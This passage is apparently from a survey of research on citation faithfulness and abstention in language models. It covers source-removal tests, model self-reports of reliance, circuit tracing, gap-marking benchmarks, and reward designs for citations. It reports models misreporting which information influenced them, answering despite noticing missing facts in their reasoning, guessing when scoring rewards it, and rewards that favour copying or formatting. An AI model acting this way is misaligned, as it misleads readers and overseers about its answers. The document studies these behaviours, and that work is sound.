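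In an early version of the test, the researchers changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year. Correcting this oversight lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Anyone who runs such a test has to change the fact everywhere the model could read it.

Models usually followed the passages even when they had the fact in their weights. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any documents, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. This is good evidence that the model uses its sources, but it doesn't establish what happens in ordinary use, where the passages and the weights usually agree and both may contribute to the same word.

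Abbas and colleagues also checked whether removal tests could identify which answers came from the model's memory. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. They suspect that repeated information explains the low scores, which fits the arithmetic for five interchangeable pages. ContextCite may still be good at measuring how much a passage contributes to an answer, which is a different task from determining which value the model uses when values conflict.

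Entailment models also did no better than guessing. The experiment mainly shows that these entailment models overlook changed dates. The researchers had removed the true value from every passage, so the cited text contradicted the answer and a careful reader would have noticed. Their own explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check passes. That argument is sound for ordinary passages but not for these altered ones.

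The most successful detector compared the probability of the disputed value with and without the passages, and scored 0.79 on average. But answers from memory are rare, so at most 45% of the answers it flagged came from memory. It also mostly detects whether a model could have answered from memory, which is weak evidence that the model did.

### Asking the model what it relied on

Another approach is to ask the model what influenced its answer, then check its report by removing the supplied information. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) did this with user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from other AI systems. Each prompt ended by telling the model to add a line beginning "RELIED ON:" that named any supplied information its answer depended on, or said "none".

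Suppose a user suggests that Orazio Gentileschi died in Pisa, and the model agrees. The researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion and count how often the model answers Pisa:

| Answer with the suggestion | "Pisa" without it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pisa | 0 or 1 of 4 | Influential |
| Pisa | 2 of 4 | Not scored |
| Pisa | 3 or 4 of 4 | Not influential |
| Something else | Any number | Not influential |

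By this definition, information that merely makes the model more confident in its answer isn't influential. Neither is a wrong suggestion that prompts the model to correct it.

The score is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the influential cases that the model credits and the non-influential cases that it leaves uncredited. A model that always credits the suggestion scores 0.50, and so does one that never does. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions. These are six of them:

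| Model | Credits a suggestion that mattered | Credits one that didn't | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models rarely admitted that a suggestion had changed their answer, while GPT-5 mini credited suggestions almost regardless of whether they mattered.

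Suggestions seldom changed the models' answers, though. Depending on the model, wrong suggestions influenced between 0.6% and 5.9% of answers to trivia questions, and between 3.1% and 11.8% of answers to questions about common misconceptions. A user's suggestion is also quite different from a document, and even the same model's results varied with the type of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.96 when the information was an answer key in the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), but 0.53 when it was a user's suggestion.

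The researchers then trained four open models to report more accurately, with a method they call CREDIT. The model answers a question with some supplied information and writes its "RELIED ON" line. Software labels the information as influential or not by asking again without it. It then replaces only that final line with a true one and trains the model on the result. Nobody has to label anything by hand. These are the results for users' suggestions on the main test set:

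| Model | All answers, before and after | Answers that agree with the suggestion, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.49 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.68 → 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.64 → 0.74 |

The right-hand column is more informative because it covers only answers that match the suggestion. Over all answers, a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because a model seldom gives a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced it. That rule is useless when every answer matches, and the gains from training are then smaller but still substantial.

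Simpler methods did little for Qwen3-8B. Telling the model to name information only if its answer would change without it raised the score from 0.49 to 0.51. Training on the same final lines in shuffled order gave 0.50, so the gain didn't come from learning the format. When the researchers trained the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74 but the final answer stayed at 0.50. A user who sees only the answer would therefore not learn about the influence, though a developer who reads the reasoning might.

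The most relevant result for citing documents is that CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on passages that other researchers had written to argue for wrong answers to science questions. It barely helped with notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63), which weren't part of the training. Training on users' suggestions alone lowered the score for tool results from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to credit either the user or nothing.

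When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 0.64 to 0.75. Zhou and colleagues did not test anything like a research report, which may draw on dozens of sources, many of which agree with each other. Their definition also removes only one piece at a time, so, like any other removal test, it has difficulty when two passages are each sufficient on their own.

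### Looking inside the model

All of these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) instead traces how the internal parts of Llama 3.1 8B determine whether it cites. This kind of model processes text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between words, and a feed-forward network, which processes each word separately.

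They ran each question twice, with one short document each time. One version of the prompt contained "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other contained a similar sentence about something else. Both asked for the capital of Uganda. The instructions told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After the answer, the model could either open a citation with a bracket or end the sentence with a period.

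The researchers then copied the internal values of one part of the model from one run into the other, which is called activation patching. They measured how far this moved the model from a period toward a bracket:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the period. Suppose this preference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying one part into the irrelevant run raises the preference to 0, the score is 0.5, meaning that part restored half of the difference.

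The pathway started with the name in the question. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and the result reached the second "Uganda", in the question. Copying the internal values at that word from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both. The model seemed to have marked the name as one that the document mentions. Many attention heads in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting just one could remove more than 60% of the citation behavior, but restoring one usually brought back only 10 to 30%. The internal values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive.

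van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shallow rule of matching names, and that the process that produces the citation can run alongside the one that produces the answer. If that is right, a citation could appear whenever the document and the question share a name, whether or not the model took the answer from the document.

The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The relevant document differed from the irrelevant one in both subject and usefulness, and even a careful reader has to notice that a document is about Uganda before using it. A better test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model still cited it, the rule would be shallow. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much that process overlaps with how it chooses the citation.

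The researchers had more success changing the behavior. Strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20% produced more than 90% of the missing citations in their selected examples, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening the necessary parts to 60% of their original strength removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On 6,808 harder questions that needed several documents, strengthening the same parts raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative gain but still a very poor result. The interventions change how often the model cites, but none makes a citation depend on whether the model used the document.

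Memory and reading may also be harder to separate inside a model than the definitions suggest. *FACTUM* (2026) uses signals from inside the model to detect bad citations. It found that strong activity in the feed-forward networks, the main route for stored knowledge, helps a model cite correctly, whereas earlier research had attributed false statements to too much reliance on stored knowledge. A model probably needs some of that knowledge to understand a document, so separating the two completely may be impossible.

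### Who needs more than support

Someone who wants to know when Artemisia joined the academy needs a reliable page that gives the year. Whether the model read that page or remembered the date makes no difference to them. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if it backs a statement and contributive if it helped cause it. The corroborative sources don't depend on the model, because the same citations would serve if a different model had written the same sentence. (That paper reserves "contributive" for training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues extend it to documents in the prompt.)

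Wallat and colleagues argue that in law and medicine, where documents are complex and checking them takes expertise, it isn't enough for a cited source to support the claim. But a reader who can't tell whether a guideline supports a claim mainly needs a better way to check that. Learning that the model used the guideline helps little, because a model can use a source and still misread it.

The case for faithfulness is stronger when checking each citation can't reveal the problem. A system that settles on an answer and then looks for pages that agree can give every sentence a citation that supports it, yet leave out all the evidence against the answer. A reader who relies on the answer as a fair summary of the evidence needs to know how the system arrived at it.

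If a hospital replaces a guideline, its assistant should give the new dose, not the one it learned in training. Developers can test this by changing a fact in the source and asking again. Even with small, believable changes to dates, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the old value 8.5% of the time. That is a small model, and a hospital would have to repeat the test with its own model and documents.

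How much a model's answer counts as evidence also depends on what caused it. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a model agrees with an answer the user suggested, the agreement is independent confirmation if the model would have given that answer anyway, but adds nothing if the model gave it only because of the suggestion. The same reasoning applies to a document, except that the confirmation may not be independent, because the model may have learned the fact in training from the same encyclopedia entry that a search later retrieves. None of these tests can trace a fact in the weights to its source. They also can't show whether five cited pages are independent of each other. All five may have copied the same press release, and the only way to find out is to check where the pages got their information.

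## Testing whether a model says what its sources lack

In the opening example, none of the pages mentioned Artemisia Gentileschi's death, but the answer still gave a city and a year. A model that has a fact in its weights can fill a gap like this without the reader noticing. It would do better to state the fact and mark the sentence as unsupported, leave the fact out, or decline to answer.

The best option depends on what the user asked. If the question is about Artemisia's whole life and one date is missing, marking one sentence is enough, and declining would withhold an otherwise good answer. If the question is only where she died, a model supposed to use only the pages should reply that they don't contain the answer. Leaving a fact out can't mislead the reader about it, but the reader can't tell whether the pages lacked it or the model left it out as unimportant.

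Most tests cover only one of these options, and a model that handles one well may handle another badly.

### Marking a single sentence

KaLMA, the knowledge-graph task from 2023, tests whether models mark unsupported sentences. Li and colleagues call this setting "conscious incompetence", a term from psychology for the stage at which people know what they don't know. The model puts [NA], short for "Not Applicable Citation", on a sentence when the graph can't support something in it worth verifying. If the graph supports part of the sentence, it can carry both an ordinary citation and [NA].

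The model learns to put [NA] after facts missing from its sources by following one line of instructions and one worked example. To make the example, Li and colleagues took the Wikidata records for Artemisia Gentileschi and her father Orazio and deleted several facts, including her date of birth and his occupation. They then wrote an answer that uses some of the deleted facts and marks them. It gives her date of birth as July 8, 1596, followed by [NA], and then her birthplace with a normal citation.

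The example doesn't always follow its own rule. The shortened record also lacks Orazio's birthplace, yet the answer states that he was born in Pisa and died in London, with a citation only for the place of death and no [NA] for the birthplace. It also calls Artemisia his eldest child without an [NA], though the record doesn't show this. A model that copied this example would mark some gaps and skip others.

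The marked birth date is doubtful, since another sample sentence in the paper gives the year as 1593 and adds that her birth certificate points to 1590. If Li and colleagues had left Wikidata's 1596 date in the record, the marked sentence would have matched its source and carried an ordinary citation. The presence or absence of an [NA] mark therefore shows only whether the graph supports a statement, not whether the statement is true.

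The [NA] mark can help readers find a mistake without checking the whole answer. One question to ChatGPT was about the writer Stephen Crane, and the record listed his university and its baseball team. ChatGPT added that he had based a story called "The Eighty-Yard Run" on playing football there, and marked that sentence [NA]. The story is by Irwin Shaw, who was born in 1913, after Crane's death.

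### Deleting facts to create known gaps

Nobody can list everything that a knowledge graph lacks, so Li and colleagues created gaps of their own. They began with the right graph for each question and deleted one of the facts needed for the answer. They then deleted a second and a third, and had the model answer again after each deletion. Two scores compare the marks with the deleted facts:

- [NA] precision = marked sentences that state a deleted fact / all marked sentences
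- [NA] recall = deleted facts stated in a marked sentence / all deleted facts

The researchers use the entailment model TRUE to check whether a sentence states a fact. Suppose they delete Artemisia's place of death and the name of her teacher. The model being tested writes "She died in Naples [NA]" and "She was famous for her dramatic lighting [NA]", and never mentions a teacher. Only the first of the two marked sentences states a deleted fact, so precision is 1/2. That sentence covers one of the two deleted facts, so recall is also 1/2.

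Recall stayed at about 15% whether one, two or three facts were missing, while precision rose with each deletion. Li and colleagues conclude that the models can identify missing knowledge to a limited extent, and that they mark it more accurately when more facts are missing.

Precision would rise as more facts are deleted even if the model behaved the same way each time. If it always marked the same ten sentences, and each deleted fact appeared in a different one of them, precision would be 10% with one fact deleted and 30% with three. The steady recall fits this explanation, since a model that was getting better at noticing gaps should have found a larger share of them.

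Precision also counts some correct marks as errors. In the worked example, the answer has [NA] on a sentence about Artemisia's use of light and shade, which the record doesn't cover. That mark is right, but this test would count it as an error unless the researchers had deleted that fact. The mark on ChatGPT's false claim about Crane would be counted the same way. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues describe an exception that counts a marked sentence as correct if the sentence doesn't answer the question at all. The formal definition doesn't include this exception, so it is unclear which rule they used for the results.

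### What a recall of 15% means

A model can score badly on [NA] recall without misleading anyone. Suppose the deleted fact is that Artemisia died in Naples:

| What the model writes | Does it count toward recall? |
|---|---|
| She died in Naples [NA]. | Yes |
| She died in Naples. | No |
| Nothing about her death | No |
| The graph does not give her place of death [NA]. | No |
| She died in Florence [NA]. | No |

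Only the second reply hides the gap. The third doesn't mention it, and the fourth states exactly what is missing but scores zero because it doesn't entail "place of death: Naples". To score, the model has to have the missing fact in its weights and state it, so a model that strictly followed an instruction to use only the graph would have a recall of zero.

The more useful figure would be the share of deleted facts that the model marks when it states them. If 100 facts are missing, a recall of 15% means the model stated and marked 15 of them. If it stated only 20 of the missing facts, it marked three quarters of them, which is fairly careful, but if it stated 60, it marked only a quarter. Li and colleagues don't report how many deleted facts the models stated without marking, so their 15% fits either case. Their result also comes from 2023 models. A repeat with current models should count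 each of the five replies in the table separately.

### Why citation recall fell

The deletions also lowered ordinary citation recall. Part of this is arithmetic, because the model can't cite a deleted fact. If it went on citing the remaining facts as often as before, recall with three of the average 6.8 needed facts deleted would be:

57.1% × (6.8 − 3) / 6.8 = 31.9%

| Facts deleted | Expected from the deletions alone | Measured |
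|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 48.7% | 42.5% |
| 2 | 40.3% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 31.9% | 20.4% |

With three facts deleted, the deletions account for about 25 of the 37 points lost. The model may also cite less in general when the graph has gaps. The published precision and recall imply about 13 citations per answer with the complete graph and 8.5 with three facts deleted. Citations of facts that weren't on the needed list fell from about nine to seven, although the researchers had deleted none of those. (This assumes that the model cites each needed fact at most once.)

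The other possibility is that the deleted facts were the ones the model cited most readily. Li and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. If the model had cited those three facts 83% of the time in the complete graph, deleting them would by itself account for the whole drop. This explanation fits the first step less well. One fact in 6.8 accounts for 14.7 points of recall, and recall fell by 14.6, so the model must have cited the deleted fact almost every time for the explanation to hold. As noted earlier, the 42.5% may also be a copying error.

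### When the retrieved documents lack the answer

When a system with retrieval gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed the necessary page, or the model may have misused a page that had everything it needed. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separate these cases by labeling the documents before they look at the answer. The documents are sufficient if they provide a plausible answer to the question, even if it is wrong, so an outdated page that names last year's champion can be sufficient.

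In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the document states that he lives in Paris. The document is insufficient because he could live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. A working system could use this sufficiency label before it answers, because the label requires only the question and the documents, while an entailment test also requires a proposed answer to compare with the documents.

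Gemini 1.5 Pro assigned the labels in most of the study. It agreed with people on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. TRUE agreed with them on 83%, even though it also received the correct answer. Searching the documents for the words of that answer matched people's labels in 81% of cases.

The labels also showed that the documents in popular test sets often lack the answer. Gemini labeled the documents sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time, but for only about 45% in Musique and 44% in HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts. A model that answers every question in Musique and HotpotQA relies on memory or guesswork for more than half of them.

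The 115 cases with human labels give the clearest picture of what models do in each situation. All of these models date from 2024:

| Model | Sufficient: right | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
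| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% | 5% | 18% | 8% | 73% | 19% |
| Gemma 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

These percentages correspond to 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 21 wrong answers, 19 of them when the documents were insufficient. A better search or a greater readiness to decline could have prevented nearly all of its errors. GPT-4o gave 16 wrong answers, half of them when the documents contained an answer, so better retrieval would not have prevented those. The total error rates alone don't show that the two systems need different fixes. The sample is small, so a few different questions could change these proportions.

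Models can also answer correctly when the documents are insufficient. On the larger test sets, the strongest models did so for 35% to 62% of such questions. Some questions allow only "yes" or "no", so a guess is often right. For others, the model had learned either the answer or the one missing fact in training. Some of the labels were also wrong.

Joren and colleagues count a right answer as correct even when the documents are insufficient to support it. This is a problem for a system that cites its sources, because a reader who opened the search results would not find the answer there. The study's prompt also told the models to use only those results. Counting these answers as failures changes which model looks best. With insufficient documents, GPT-4o was wrong less often than Gemini 1.5 Flash (15% against 19%). If every answer given without sufficient documents counts as a failure, GPT-4o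 failed 38% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 27%.

Joren and colleagues also report that models declined to answer less often once they had documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from declining every question to 18.6% of them, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is intended, since retrieval makes more questions answerable. The figures don't show how much of it came from questions that the documents still couldn't answer.

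### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

A gap in the documents is only one reason to decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give her without mentioning her weight. Other questions rest on a false assumption, ask for an opinion, leave the user's intention unclear, concern something nobody knows, or ask about events after the model's training.

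The researchers also made unanswerable math and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. They measured abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model avoided a definite answer. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, whose medical questions lack details about the patient. Size made almost no difference to the average scores of Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Two models that other researchers had trained to reason at length declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same mismatch.

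These averages combine very different kinds of missing information. A system with a search tool shouldn't decline a question because the answer has changed since training, since it can look up the new answer. But a search can't find some facts, such as the weight of the user's dog. MediQ and the shortened math problems are closer to KaLMA's test, because the text given to the model lacks the necessary information.

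The benchmark also defines abstention broadly. A reply counts if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. "She died in Naples, but the sources don't confirm it" could therefore count as abstaining, even though it gives the answer. That may be the most helpful reply, but readers can't tell from the score whether a model gave it or a flat "I don't know".

The models in this study are from 2024 and early 2025, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparison with reasoning models also relies mainly on two pairs of models. Tests that varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

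### Searching for an answer that doesn't exist

Search tools let a model fail in a new way, by searching until it finds something that resembles an answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves by topic and length. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is unanswerable because it could mean the country or the US state, while the matching answerable question specifies the country. In another pair, the unanswerable question is how many eggs tigers lay, and the answerable one is how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

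Nine models answered questions with and without a tool that let them search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. Searching raised the average share of answerable questions they got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, a gain of about 13 percentage points. The share of unanswerable questions they declined fell from about 54% to 48%, a loss of six or seven points. Xie and colleagues give these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the scores without search.

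Most of the loss in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which declined 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average, though Kimi-K2 gained half a point. For most of the models, search made many more answers correct and reduced abstention only slightly.

Even without search, the models had a larger problem with questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as the one about Georgia. They declined only 28% of these, compared with 65% of questions about unknowable facts and 70% of questions with false assumptions. Search lowered the 28% to 22%. The models rarely asked what the user meant, and they couldn't learn that from more documents about either Georgia.

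The researchers also measured the cost of each correct response, counting a refusal as correct if the question was unanswerable:

cost per correct response = total of (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / number of correct responses

When o4-mini's limit on search rounds was raised from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions improved greatly with one search and peaked at around seven. As the limit rose, the model abstained less often and its token use kept growing. A deep research version of the same model used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search. For most models, the failures that used the most tokens were answers to unanswerable questions, because the models searched repeatedly for information that wasn't there.

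Whether the model declined was closely related to what the search returned. Another language model sorted the retrieved documents into those that appeared to support an answer and those that suggested there was none, for instance by contradicting the question's assumption. The six models tested declined 89% to 99% of the time when all of this evidence suggested there was no answer, and 16% to 20% of the time when all of it appeared to support one.

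Documents that discourage an answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches found for unanswerable questions. This makes sense because people seldom write that something hasn't happened yet, such as that nobody has won the next World Cup. But the researchers didn't assign the evidence at random. Many pages call a famous unsolved problem unsolved, and a model might decline to answer it without reading any of them. When the researchers added ten invented discouraging documents per question to the collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. This is weak evidence against an effect, since the searches may seldom have found the new documents.

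GPT-4o-mini declined to answer less often after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, and about as often as before, or slightly more, after a series of unanswerable ones. Single-question tests can therefore overstate how often an assistant will decline in a long conversation.

### Scoring wrong answers below silence

A test that counts only right answers encourages guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and a refusal never is. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, subtract the wrong answers. Their benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and models answer from their weights, without documents or tools. The prompt tells them to be clear if they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The main score is:

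score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly right answers and refusals count as zero. The researchers also report a hallucination rate, which covers only the questions that the model failed to get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Multiplying this rate by the share of questions that the model didn't get right gives wrong answers as a share of all questions. These are the results for four models from the original 2025 test, worked out from the published figures:

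| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |

Which model ranks first depends on the measure. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the most correct answers, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the fewest wrong answers and left the most questions unanswered, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score.

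A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models tested. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers in a later version. The right penalty depends on the use. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. If a wrong answer about a drug dose does twice as much harm as a right one does good, all four models in the table would do worse than a program that declined every question.

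Models have since improved a great deal. In later rankings by Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, and then GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is larger than the rise in scores.

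At its highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. Its score of 67 therefore means that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or is only partly right on the remaining 9%. It makes few mistakes because its knowledge is broad, but its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, is about 57% (12 / 21).

Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4%. Its score must be 64 or lower, because the three highest scores all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2. It therefore gets at most about 65% of the questions right and no more than 4% wrong. So a leading model can be very good at not guessing, at least when the prompt asks it not to. Whether that is worth about 14 or more fewer right answers per hundred questions again depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

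A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer almost everything. In the earlier ranking that GPT-6 Astra led, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. In the current ranking, another small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third with 8%.

These closed-book scores measure whether a model can identify the limits of its memory, not whether it can detect a gap in its sources, and the two can require opposite behavior. A model that can recall where Artemisia died should answer "Naples" in a closed-book test. If it must cite pages that never mention her death, it should mark the sentence as unsourced or leave it out. A model with more knowledge can fill more of these gaps, and more of its additions will be true. Tests that reward any correct answer, including those by Joren and colleagues, will score the true additions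 as successes, even though the reader has no source to check.

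## Training models to cite accurately and to decline

A model that answers without support is often doing what its training rewarded. Most tests give credit only for right answers, which encourages guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading is a major reason models still invent facts after training meant to stop them.

### Why guessing pays

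Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score = p − c × (1 − p)

This is better than declining only if:

p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
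| 9 | 90% |

When c is 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. AA-Omniscience sets c to 1, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give only right-or-wrong marks, with no credit for "I don't know". They propose putting the penalty in the question itself, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

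Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive. If a search finds no answer, a guess still scores better on average than an admission.

A model starts guessing when it first learns to imitate text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to decline instead, but not if it loses points for each refusal.

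The arithmetic is certain, but its effect on real models is less certain because it depends on how much developers train their models to do well on such benchmarks, which the paper doesn't measure. Gemini 4 Carbon rarely guesses, which shows that a developer can overcome the incentive to guess.

### Recognizing a name without knowing the fact

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the internal mechanism that makes a model decline. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a circuit that is active by default leads the model to reply that it lacks information. A "known answer" signal, which responds to familiar names, can suppress this circuit. The model answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. After researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" signal, the model replied that Batkin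 plays chess.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in Google's small Gemma 2 models. One signal responded to names the model could recall facts about, and another to names it couldn't. The second responded to the invented names of a basketball player (Wilson Brown), a film (*20 Angry Men*) and a Beatles song ("Turquoise Submarine").

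Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the two-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly across the 100 questions. The effects were weaker in the larger models tested.

These signals seem to depend more on the name than on the particular fact. A model asked about a famous painter could therefore fail to decline even when none of the supplied pages contains the answer. Neither study tested this, since both asked questions without documents. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

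### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can check whether those steps mention that information is missing. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave models questions that lacked a necessary fact. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters mentioned the missing fact in its reasoning in 52.9% of cases but declined to answer in only 21.1%. It therefore answered about 60% of the questions for which it had mentioned the missing fact. The figures for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 were similar, at 45.3% and 18.6%.

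*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same families. The reasoning models were worse at declining underspecified tasks, although the first quarter of their reasoning usually mentioned that information was missing. Much of the rest was repeated attempts to solve the problem.

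Training for reasoning probably causes this. Developers mostly use problems that have answers and reward the model for reaching them, so it gets no reward for declining. A model may need less new knowledge to decline well than its final answers suggest, because its reasoning often already contains the relevant doubt.

### Rewards for citations

The simplest way to train a model to cite is to filter its own answers, a method called rejection sampling:

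1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. Software scores them for correctness, citation recall and citation precision.
3. The developer trains the model further on the answers with the best scores.

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of score but also learns from the bad answers. In a popular version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and software compares each with the rest of the group:

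advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) applied rejection sampling and reinforcement learning to Llama 2. Citation recall and precision rose consistently, while correctness stayed level or improved. The trained models matched or beat ChatGPT on some measures. Scoring the parts of an answer separately worked better than giving the whole answer one score.

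The correctness score matters here because copied text does so well on citation scores alone. Even with it, the wording of the judge's instructions can encourage copying. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, uses this reward:

citation reward = 0.6 × citation F1 + 0.4 × format score

Its judge receives a description of full support that includes the words "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical," so training on its verdicts favors copying over summarizing. The formula also rewards formatting. If the format score can reach 1, a report with neatly formatted citations that support nothing still scores 0.4.

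Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, tried to catch such tricks during training. They started with Qwen3-8B, trained it to imitate about 16,000 examples of GPT-5 searching and answering, and then used reinforcement learning on open-ended research questions. Most of the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. An LLM judge scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. As training went on, another model compared the agent's answers and added new criteria, some of which penalized bad habits such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision.

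Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. On a benchmark of scientific questions that also grades citations, the score rose from 72.3 to 88.3. The separate reward for citations may have contributed little to these gains. Shao and colleagues split one training run into two branches, with and without that reward, and both performed about equally well. They credit the rubrics for the gains. But the branches could still differ in citation quality despite similar overall scores, and the rubrics may already have rewarded supporting claims with sources.

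Another approach pays for evidence only when the answer is right. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses this reward for search agents:

reward = (1 − α) × correct + α × correct × evidence score

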